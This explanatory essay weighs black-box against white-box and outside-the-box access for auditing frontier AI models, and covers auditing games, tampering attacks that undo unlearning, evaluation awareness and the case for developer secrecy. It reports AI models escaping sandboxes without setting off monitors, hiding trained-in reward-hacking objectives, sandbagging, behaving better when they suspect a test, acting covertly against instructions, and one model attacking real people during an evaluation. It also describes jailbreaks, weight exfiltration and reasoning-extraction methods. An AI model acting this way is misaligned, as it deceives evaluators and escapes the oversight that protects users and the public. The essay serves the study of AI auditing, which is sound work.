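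Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that people have written some of the most effective attacks by hand. They also report that researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open-weight model and then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. This is good evidence that gradients are useful, but it also means outsiders can get part of the benefit without white-box access to the closed model.

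Auditors can also alter a model's activations directly instead of writing prompts. This can help because a network's internal representation of an idea such as deception may be simpler than the many sentences that could express it. If no alteration within some range makes the model misbehave, the auditor has covered many possible prompts at once. But the test can overstate the risk, because some altered states may not correspond to any prompt a user could write. In 2024, the evidence that resistance to these alterations carries over to ordinary inputs came mainly from image models.

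Black-box tests that find no fault can support a claim that the fault is absent only by accumulating examples. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor might worry that a chatbot changes its answers once a user reveals that she is conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the same questions while posing as each kind of user and compare the answers. If the answers match, the auditor knows only that the model treated both users alike on those questions, and another question might still produce a difference.

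With white-box access, the auditor can record the model's activations during many such conversations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from them. If the user's politics cannot be recovered from the activations, the model has no basis for tailoring its answers to them. That is stronger evidence than a set of answers that show no tailoring, because it also applies to questions the auditor never asked.

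The auditor would have to rule out other explanations for a probe's result. A probe may fail because it is too simple to detect information that the network stores in a complicated form. The conversations, like test prompts, also have to be representative. A capable chatbot will probably represent what a user has told it outright, so many such probes will succeed. Success does not prove sycophancy, because the model might represent the user's politics without using that information in its answers. The auditor could then alter the relevant activations and see whether the answers change, which also requires white-box access. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect and still under development.

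Srivastava calculates how many samples an auditor needs when using a probe that detects, with some errors, the internal state in which a model misbehaves. The number is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the probe's quality and equals 1 for a perfect probe, so halving the quality quadruples the number of samples. However, Srivastava's comparison is slightly biased toward white-box access. The white-box evaluator can also draw samples from real use, which the black-box evaluator never sees, so some of the advantage may come from better data.

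Fine-tuning can show auditors what a model could do if someone removed its restraints. Language models learn about how to commit crimes from the internet text in their training data. Developers then train them not to use that knowledge, but it often survives. An auditor who fine-tunes a model on a few examples of complying with harmful requests can find out whether its refusal hid an ability. This is especially important for models with open weights, models that thieves might steal, and closed models that customers can fine-tune through an API. If the model still cannot do the task after a serious attempt at fine-tuning, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability than a refusal would be.

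### What data, code and internal tests reveal

Even complete access to a model leaves out much of its history. An auditor cannot recover the training documents from the weights, except for passages the model has memorised. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked. Auditors with the data can also check for copyrighted works, test questions, and text that an attacker planted to give the model a backdoor.

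A model's training data can suggest where to look for dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers tell evaluators how much of the data concerns subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, and how much of that material got past the filters meant to remove it. An evaluator who knows that a filter missed many virology papers, for example, has a reason to test the model thoroughly on virology. The tests would still be necessary because the figures would not show what the model learned from the papers.

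The developer's code saves auditors time, because fine-tuning a large model requires settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding. An auditor who has to start from nothing may do it badly, and if the attempt fails to bring out a dangerous ability, the model looks as safe as one that lacks it. Advice from the developer's engineers can help for the same reason. After METR, an independent evaluation group, audited one of Anthropic's models, the company wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach.

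Records of the development process can point to problems that auditors would not otherwise think to test for. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow section of the population, for example, the model may have picked up their biases. Documents also show what the developer knew and how it responded, which matters when an auditor is judging the company's conduct as well as its product. They could show that engineers reported a fault and managers released the model anyway, which access to the weights would not reveal.

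With the developer's own test results, auditors can concentrate on what the developer missed and check its public claims. A company might publish results only for the version with all its safeguards in place, which could make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Full reports and transcripts would expose this. They would also help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that the company tested poorly. Evaluators have sometimes received much less. In one case Charnock and colleagues describe, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

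### Two conclusions and a warning

Casper and colleagues concluded that properly interpreting an audit's results requires "transparency regarding model access and evaluation methods". They also concluded that auditors who can see a model's internals or the developer's records can apply "substantially more scrutiny" than auditors who see only outputs, and that anyone who wants more scrutiny should give auditors more access.

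Both conclusions are modest and well supported by the evidence. A report that finds no dangerous abilities is weak evidence if the evaluators had a few days with an API, and considerably stronger if they fine-tuned the model and read the company's test results. The article also makes the stronger claim that white-box and thorough outside-the-box access are necessary, though not sufficient, for rigour. Whether they are necessary depends on what the audit is trying to establish. Kaur's figures suggest that a few hundred well-chosen queries can settle whether a model often produces a common kind of harm, but those queries cannot settle whether it would ever produce a rare and catastrophic one, which is the question that most concerns safety researchers.

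As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the most advanced models had all been black-box, apart from a little documentation. Casper and colleagues also warn that this temporary arrangement could become the permanent standard, because norms tend to become "sticky" once regulators have adopted them. Some companies had an interest in that outcome. While lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated.

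The authors expected the harm to build up over time. Researchers without access cannot develop better auditing methods, and the shortage of good methods then makes access look less valuable. Meanwhile, weak audits may reassure the public and regulators without good reason. They thought developers could grant deeper access without serious risk of leaks, for instance by having auditors work on company premises.

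Two years later, evaluators still usually started with black-box access, although they could ask for a more extensive form of it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, Casper again among them, proposed three access levels and matched them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| Level | Main access to the model | Main information about it | Standard in the code |
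|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities and fine-tuning | Adds detailed descriptions of internal test methods | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and custom forms of fine-tuning | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More innovative |

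AL1 gives an evaluator far more than an ordinary customer gets, but it is still black-box access, and under this reading of the code it counts as best practice. The authors thought companies could already provide AL2 without significant security risks. AL3 was mostly hypothetical, because to their knowledge no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the same month, likewise describes outside access to model internals, source code, training data and internal results as "highly limited" and always at the developer's discretion.

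## Whether testing outputs is enough

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms for a living, read Casper and colleagues' article in February 2024 hoping to learn what she could do with deeper access, but it did not persuade her that she needed it. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she rejected all five of the limits they attributed to black-box audits. Her argument fits the systems she audits, which have already made decisions about real people, better than it fits an unreleased language model. However, later experiments have also weakened the claim that looking inside a model gives better results.

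### Judging a system by how it treats people

O'Neil thinks an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, not why. She gives the example of an algorithm from the health company Optum. If it treats black patients badly, the auditor's job is to find that out. She grants that black-box access keeps auditors from studying a system's parts separately and gives engineers little help with repairs. But she leaves repairs to the engineers, because auditors who were also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for problems they could fix.

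O'Neil also grants that black-box methods of explaining a decision are unreliable. She thinks nearly all explanations of algorithms are nonsense and that even the programmers do not understand what they have written, so auditors should test for harm instead of looking for explanations. Casper and colleagues had warned that a system might pass a simple discrimination test while reasoning in a biased way. O'Neil replies that auditors should run many different tests, and that they need not be concerned with the system's reasoning if it consistently passes them.

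Because the number of possible inputs is vast, she uses real ones. She collects all the historical data she can get, from companies or through regulators who insist on it, and examines how the system treated actual people. Her sample therefore resembles real use, a condition of the 3/n bound that auditors' test prompts often fail to meet.

Records like these can answer ordinary questions about unequal treatment quite precisely. Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 loan applications, half from each of two groups, and its algorithm approved 60% of one group and 58% of the other. The 95% margin of error on that two-point gap is about 0.9 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The auditor would still have to check whether the groups differed in some relevant way, such as income. But inspecting the algorithm's internals would not make the auditor any more certain that the gap exists.

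A commenter on O'Neil's post worried that historical data can contain confounding factors, which an auditor needs some theory to interpret. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, ProPublica and Rudin's team drew different conclusions about race because they modelled the effect of age differently.

O'Neil and Casper's team also disagree less than the title of her post suggests. Black-box access, as Casper's team defines it, does not include a company's records of past decisions, which are closer to outside-the-box access. O'Neil can work as she does because companies hand over their data or regulators make them, and an auditor with only an API could not work that way.

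Google claimed in 2021 that there will always be better checks on a system's performance than access to its source code, which goes further than O'Neil's claim. Google is partly right about neural networks. A trained network's behaviour depends on its weights, so an auditor who could only read the source code would probably learn less than one who could only run tests. But Casper and colleagues want auditors to have much more than source code, which Google's comparison does not address. Google's claim was also about "performance", which tests on typical inputs measure well, rather than the rare failures that worry safety researchers.

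Industry groups now also make arguments that would apply even if outputs were poor evidence about a model. BSA, a software trade body, opposes a European proposal to compel access to model weights for regulators' investigations, arguing that weights are trade secrets and attractive to thieves.

### Harms that leave no record in time

An unreleased model has no history of real decisions, so evaluators have to write the inputs themselves. Once the model is in use, records accumulate, but they may contain no examples of a rare failure. A harm that occurs once in a million uses has a 95% chance of being absent from 50,000 records. An auditor checking for unfair lending can reasonably wait for more data, since a lender can compensate people it has wronged. Waiting is hard to justify when the concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the records would show this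 only after it had happened.

A reply under O'Neil's post adds that systems need constant monitoring, even when people think they understand them, because things change unexpectedly. Monitoring would extend her method to new models, since a monitor could examine each output as it appears. Monitoring works less well if a model can hide what it is doing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with models that tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

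The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But monitoring only a model's actions now misses more than it did with older models, and O'Neil's approach depends on seeing the harm.

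### Auditing games

Auditing methods are hard to compare on real models because nobody knows which faults an audit missed. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden fault and then give it to investigators who do not know what the fault is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier games with human investigators. In one of them, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model that pursued reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring a model receives in training) and that they had trained to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams discovered the objective.

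So a capable team can find an objective that a model has learned to hide. But one model and four teams are too few to establish which kind of access works best, since the teams may also have differed in skill or luck. The same people also can't repeat the exercise with different tools once they know the answer.

The other game was about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. UK AISI describes the game as a trial of ten detection methods. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

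That is evidence against relying on outputs, but it does not show that white-box methods would have succeeded. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that several promising techniques, including probes, were tried only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. A signal that separates two groups of models is much easier to find when the groups are already known. The game also had only ten models and one team of investigators, so it could not produce reliable detection rates.

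### AuditBench and its awkward result

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted a comparison they could repeat many times. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases.

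The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that did. The team then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. With fourteen behaviours, this produced 56 models.

The investigator was also an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the test 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

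Ordinary chat, with no extra tool, found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones:

| Investigator's extra tool | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
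| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant, so it may write something it has learned not to tell a user. In the second technique, the model writes the user's messages. This exposed the models that flattered Anthropic researchers, because the users they wrote often claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while no white-box tool helped.

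Of the five white-box tools, two altered activations and three tried to translate them into something readable. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the investigator did three to four percentage points worse with a white-box tool than with none.

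One reason is that the investigator used some tools badly. For the model that cheated on programming problems, a tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The honesty tool misled the investigator because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. A better investigator might have ignored these false leads. But the human auditors of a frontier model would also have limited time to make sense of noisy readings.

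A white-box tool sometimes made a large difference. Some models were biased against regulation of AI, and for one version of these models, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 14 using a tool that describes activations in words. But the investigator found it in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

AuditBench is therefore good evidence against assuming that deeper access makes an audit more successful, but weaker evidence that chatbot access is enough. The tools that worked best require control over the raw text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's, and a developer can withhold that control from customers. Without those tools, the investigator failed nearly two-thirds of the time.

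The faults were also artificial. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to leave obvious traces inside a model, which should have favoured the white-box tools. But many of the models had learned their behaviour from documents, so asking them to continue a document exposed it unusually easily. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which group best resembles future frontier models.

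The white-box tools did not include fine-tuning, and none of the investigators could search the training data or read a developer's internal reports, all of which are important parts of the access that Casper and colleagues want. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Julian Minder and others in which an AI investigator compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. That investigator identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than investigators that relied on prompts. An outside auditor could repeat the test only if the developer supplied both versions of the model.

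### Testing a model by altering it

Fine-tuning has stronger experimental support. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argued that models should face tests harsher than real use, just as engineers design buildings to withstand loads well beyond those they will carry. They compared attacks that change only the prompt with attacks that change the model's weights or activations.

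One set of experiments used unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove specific knowledge. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama model to try to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five prompt attacks and six attacks that tampered with the model. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

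| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection for unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After representation rerouting, the model still had most of the knowledge, but an auditor who tried only the prompt attacks would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. State-of-the-art unlearning could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning, a tiny amount of training. The method that held up best, tamper attack resistance, damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently.

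Testing outputs is not enough for an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune it. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report testing Llama 2 or Llama 3 with tampering attacks before releasing the weights.

For a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune, an auditor wants to know whether someone will eventually find a prompt that brings the knowledge out. Auditors cannot test prompts that have not been invented yet, so Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins and checked whether the results of tampering attacks predicted how well the prompt attacks would work. Models that were vulnerable to several kinds of tampering also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack, so it gave a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve.

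The estimate can be much too high. Fine-tuning raised the score of the representation rerouting model to 66%, but the best prompt raised it only to 28%. A regulator who treated 66% as the risk from a closed model might block a model that no customer could misuse. The relation is also only a tendency. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack scored higher than the best tampering attack. The models tested were also all small and closely related.

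These results support treating a dangerous ability recovered by fine-tuning as a warning, but the auditor who recovers it still does not know whether a user could elicit it. The experiment does not compare black-box with white-box auditors, since two of the five prompt attacks found their prompts using gradients, which require white-box access.

### Models that suspect a test

Clean test results mean little if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and sometimes for the resulting change in behaviour.

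凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI also found a remark in the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 4 Argon that the evaluator was reading it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, adds that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

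The 96% figure is the share of test runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. It does not show how often this suspicion made the model behave better, because a model may consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and act as before. An evaluator also needs to know how often the model has the same suspicion in real use, which these runs could not measure because they were all tests. If the model wondered about being tested in 96% of ordinary conversations too, its suspicion would be useless for telling the two apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how well four models distinguish evaluation from deployment, and whether they would sabotage safety research.

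*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

There is direct evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during tests that gave it opportunities to act covertly against its instructions. When they removed the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because they changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

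A smaller experiment needed no special access. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and the author calls them very tentative.

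Anyone with API access can run that experiment, so black-box auditors can find out whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behavior. But they cannot easily remove a suspicion that the model already has. If Fable 5.2 suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line, its rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

A short calculation shows how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the audit, and a dangerous one passes 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.6%:

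(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.006

Now suppose a dangerous model has a 90% chance of recognising the audit and behaving well throughout, and otherwise passes 5% of the time as before. Its overall chance of passing is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 90.5%. A pass now lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.1%.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it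 said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The same incident led AISI and Anthropic to disagree about why newer models did better, although both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Outputs alone cannot resolve the disagreement, because improved training and a better ability to recognise tests could each explain the improvement, and both would produce the same clean transcripts.

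### Apollo's case for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, another organisation that works on AI auditing, jointly recommended that evaluators assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. They want outside evaluators to have, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the model's activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer can suppress a model's evaluation awareness by altering its activations, they want outsiders to be able to do the same. Apollo earns its reputation by running such evaluations and would gain from the change, but the joint argument rests mainly on experiments that other people could repeat.

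The chain of thought is the easiest of these to use, but it reveals only the suspicions that a model writes down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. An auditor who relied on written reasoning would have thought that evaluation awareness was falling when it was rising.

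Activations can provide evidence that prompting a model through an ordinary API cannot. Apollo describes how Anthropic used probes and a tool that puts activations into words to look for test awareness that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had not written down. Anthropic found it in 6.5% of cases, while the model had written about being tested in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations related to test awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

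Deeper access does not guarantee a clear answer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5.2. The company used white-box tools to review transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked test awareness to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, even though Anthropic had the access it needed to measure this. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

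Apollo also argues that training is less likely to hide a signal in the activations than one in the outputs. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt this. Its white-box tools did worse than plain chat on the models with the stronger concealment training, although the team had trained those models only to change what they said. Altering a model can also create new faults, as when the honesty tool made models confess to things they had not done. If a model misbehaves after an auditor suppresses its test awareness, the auditor has to work out whether the change revealed an existing tendency or caused a new one.

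The experiments support a narrower claim than Apollo's: white-box access lets an auditor test whether suspicion is improving a model's behaviour, which black-box access allows only in part. The experiments do not establish that current tools measure this accurately. Researchers could check by trying the tools on models deliberately trained to behave differently under test, so that the right answer is known in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one such model from 2025.

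## The case for keeping models and methods closed

People who defend secrecy at frontier developers give five main reasons: criminals could misuse published weights, spies could steal unpublished ones, rivals could copy a model from its outputs, shared methods could speed up a race between developers, and secrets are worth money to the companies. Safety researchers made several of these arguments, some before the companies had many secrets to protect. That helps explain why many of these researchers want developers to open their models to auditors without publishing the weights.

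### Five reasons for secrecy

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban customers. If it publishes the weights, it gives up these controls and can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. This is a strong argument for withholding the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it does little to justify withholding the mix of languages in the training data, which most companies also keep secret.

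Theft would give a model's weights to someone who had gone to great trouble to get them. *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, describes one of Anthropic's defences, a cap on how much data can leave its servers. The cap relies on weights being very large and text being small. But servers that answer customers now send out around a terabyte of text a day, about the size of a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. A thief might therefore be able to send the weights out disguised as ordinary replies, unless the company checks that each reply is one the model would have produced.

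Even if a model's weights are secure, a rival can copy what the model can do through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had been extracting its models' hidden reasoning since early July. They manipulated conversations so that the models repeated the reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people at Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes K3, but gave no hard evidence.

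Two months later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. OpenAI worries that distillation transfers abilities useful for attack as well as defence, such as finding security flaws. In the supporting experiment, summarised in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact chains of thought did better than those that learned from summaries. This is direct evidence that showing users only a summary makes copying harder. On OpenAI's own benchmark, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

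O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it. When a model works alone on a long task, the first sign of a problem is often in its chain of thought, and a customer who cannot read the chain of thought may notice the problem only after it has caused damage.

The worry about racing goes back at least to 2017, when Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered what would happen if developers shared their code and scientific ideas freely. Competitors would stay closer together, leaving the leader less time for safety work. A developer can spend three months on safety work and still finish first if it leads by six months, but not if it leads by one. Openness could therefore make the winner more likely to be a developer that skipped any precaution that slowed it down or reduced performance.

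One commercial argument for secrecy, which Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter, is that a company has less reason to pay for research if competitors can use its ideas for free, and everyone may end up with fewer new ideas. But companies also gain from openness. Talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, and a company can profit from an idea it gives away if the idea makes something else it owns more valuable. In 2017 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was citing competition as a reason to publish less.

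Casper and colleagues add a motive that companies are less likely to state publicly. A thorough audit might reveal that a model performs poorly or that its developer manages risk badly, and the findings could damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits.

### Safety researchers' early support for secrecy

OpenAI's launch as an open lab in December 2015 started an argument among people who worried about advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and reported that the safety community was divided. Many people feared that secrecy would concentrate the power to create a generally intelligent system and choose its values.

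Bostrom thought the case for openness depended on what a developer disclosed. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term because it would spread useful technology. In the longer term, openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities might intensify a race to develop AI. Openness about safety techniques and an organisation's goals looked good to him whether one cared mainly about people alive now or about future generations too. He also favoured partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This is close to what auditors now ask for, though he wrote before frontier language models existed.

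In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. That November, MIRI, the nonprofit that had called for more transparent AI methods in 2013, went further. Its *2018 update* announced "nondisclosed-by-default research", under which results stayed inside the organisation unless it decided to release them. One of MIRI's concerns was that a better understanding of AI might also help people build more capable systems.

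MIRI's two positions are compatible. In 2013 it wanted engineers to be able to understand their own systems, which they can do without publishing their methods. But MIRI's secrecy, like a company's, made its claims harder to check. In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI told supporters that research had "continued apace", but they had much less to read than before if they wanted to check this.

OpenAI put some of this thinking into practice in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in stages, to give people time to study each version and discuss its effects before a larger one came out. It also gave larger versions to a few research institutions, under a legal agreement, before publishing them.

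In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described a more general approach called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets users interact with it remotely. Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool as well as information, so people can use it without possessing it. Earlier debates had treated models mainly as information, which a developer could publish or withhold. Under structured access, the developer has to limit what users can do with the model and stop them from getting round the limits by modifying or reconstructing it.

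An ordinary API lets customers use a model without obtaining its weights. De facto white-box access gives auditors a more powerful version of the same arrangement. Researchers who had accepted the arguments against publication could therefore ask for deep access without contradicting themselves.

### The reply from defenders of open models

Supporters of open weights share the fear of concentrated power that Krakovna described. If a few companies hold the only copies of the best models, they decide who may use them and on what terms, even if auditors have access. Bostrom agreed that openness might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, though he thought some of its other political effects were more troubling.

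Open weights have also been very useful to safety research. AuditBench and the tampering experiments of Che and colleagues both used Meta's Llama models. A graduate student with an unusual idea can download Llama right away, whereas a system of licensed auditors would give access to far fewer people, chosen by the developer or the law.

Defenders of open release also say that critics should compare the harm people could do with a released model to the harm they could do without it. When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which supports the defenders' argument. Withholding weights also achieves less when comparable ones are already public, and by late 2026 the best open models ranked just behind the best closed ones.

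This reply is strongest for models no more capable than the open ones people already have. It is weaker for a model well ahead of them, especially if the delay before open models catch up gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing security flaws that the model can find. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent story, so its harmlessness is little evidence about the risks of a model that can attack computer networks. A developer can also publish withheld weights later but cannot take back weights it has released. The argument for openness about data and test results is easier to make, since most of that information would not give anyone a dangerous tool.

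### Who would learn the secret

Each of the five reasons depends on who would receive the information. The table covers the public, rival developers and a bound auditor, meaning one required by contract or law to keep what she learns confidential.

| Reason for secrecy | Disclosure to the public | Disclosure to rivals | Access for a bound auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of weights | Strong objection for the most capable models | Weaker, since rivals often have similar models | Weak if the weights stay on the developer's servers |
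| Theft of weights | Publication would make theft unnecessary | Strong, because rivals are possible thieves | Some force, since a thief has one more person to target |
| Copying from outputs | Strong for exact chains of thought | Strong | Weak if the contract forbids training on them |
| Faster racing | Strong for training methods | Strong | Some force if the auditor also works with rivals |
| Commercial value | Strong | Strong | Some force, for the same reason |

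Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The company gives these limits on publication as a reason to let third-party evaluators see more.

Sharing methods with auditors still carries risks. Evaluators often work with several companies, and METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Someone who has seen how one company trains its models cannot entirely forget it when advising another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be more likely than auditors to spread know-how, because developers regularly hire researchers from one another. That is plausible, but auditors add to the risk that employees already pose. A developer can reduce this added risk by giving auditors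 only what they need to answer a particular question. For instance, an auditor checking whether dangerous virology papers got past a filter needs to see the data, but not the settings that made training efficient.

Auditors need a separate access arrangement because measures that protect a model's hidden reasoning from copying can also obstruct audits. According to O'Shei, if a customer edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that followed it, so that nobody can coax the model into revealing that reasoning in a new context. This makes sense as a defence against copying, but it also prevents customers from changing one message while keeping the model's later reasoning fixed, which is a natural way to find out what caused its behaviour. Apollo could test how o3's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour because OpenAI worked with Apollo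 to edit the model's reasoning.

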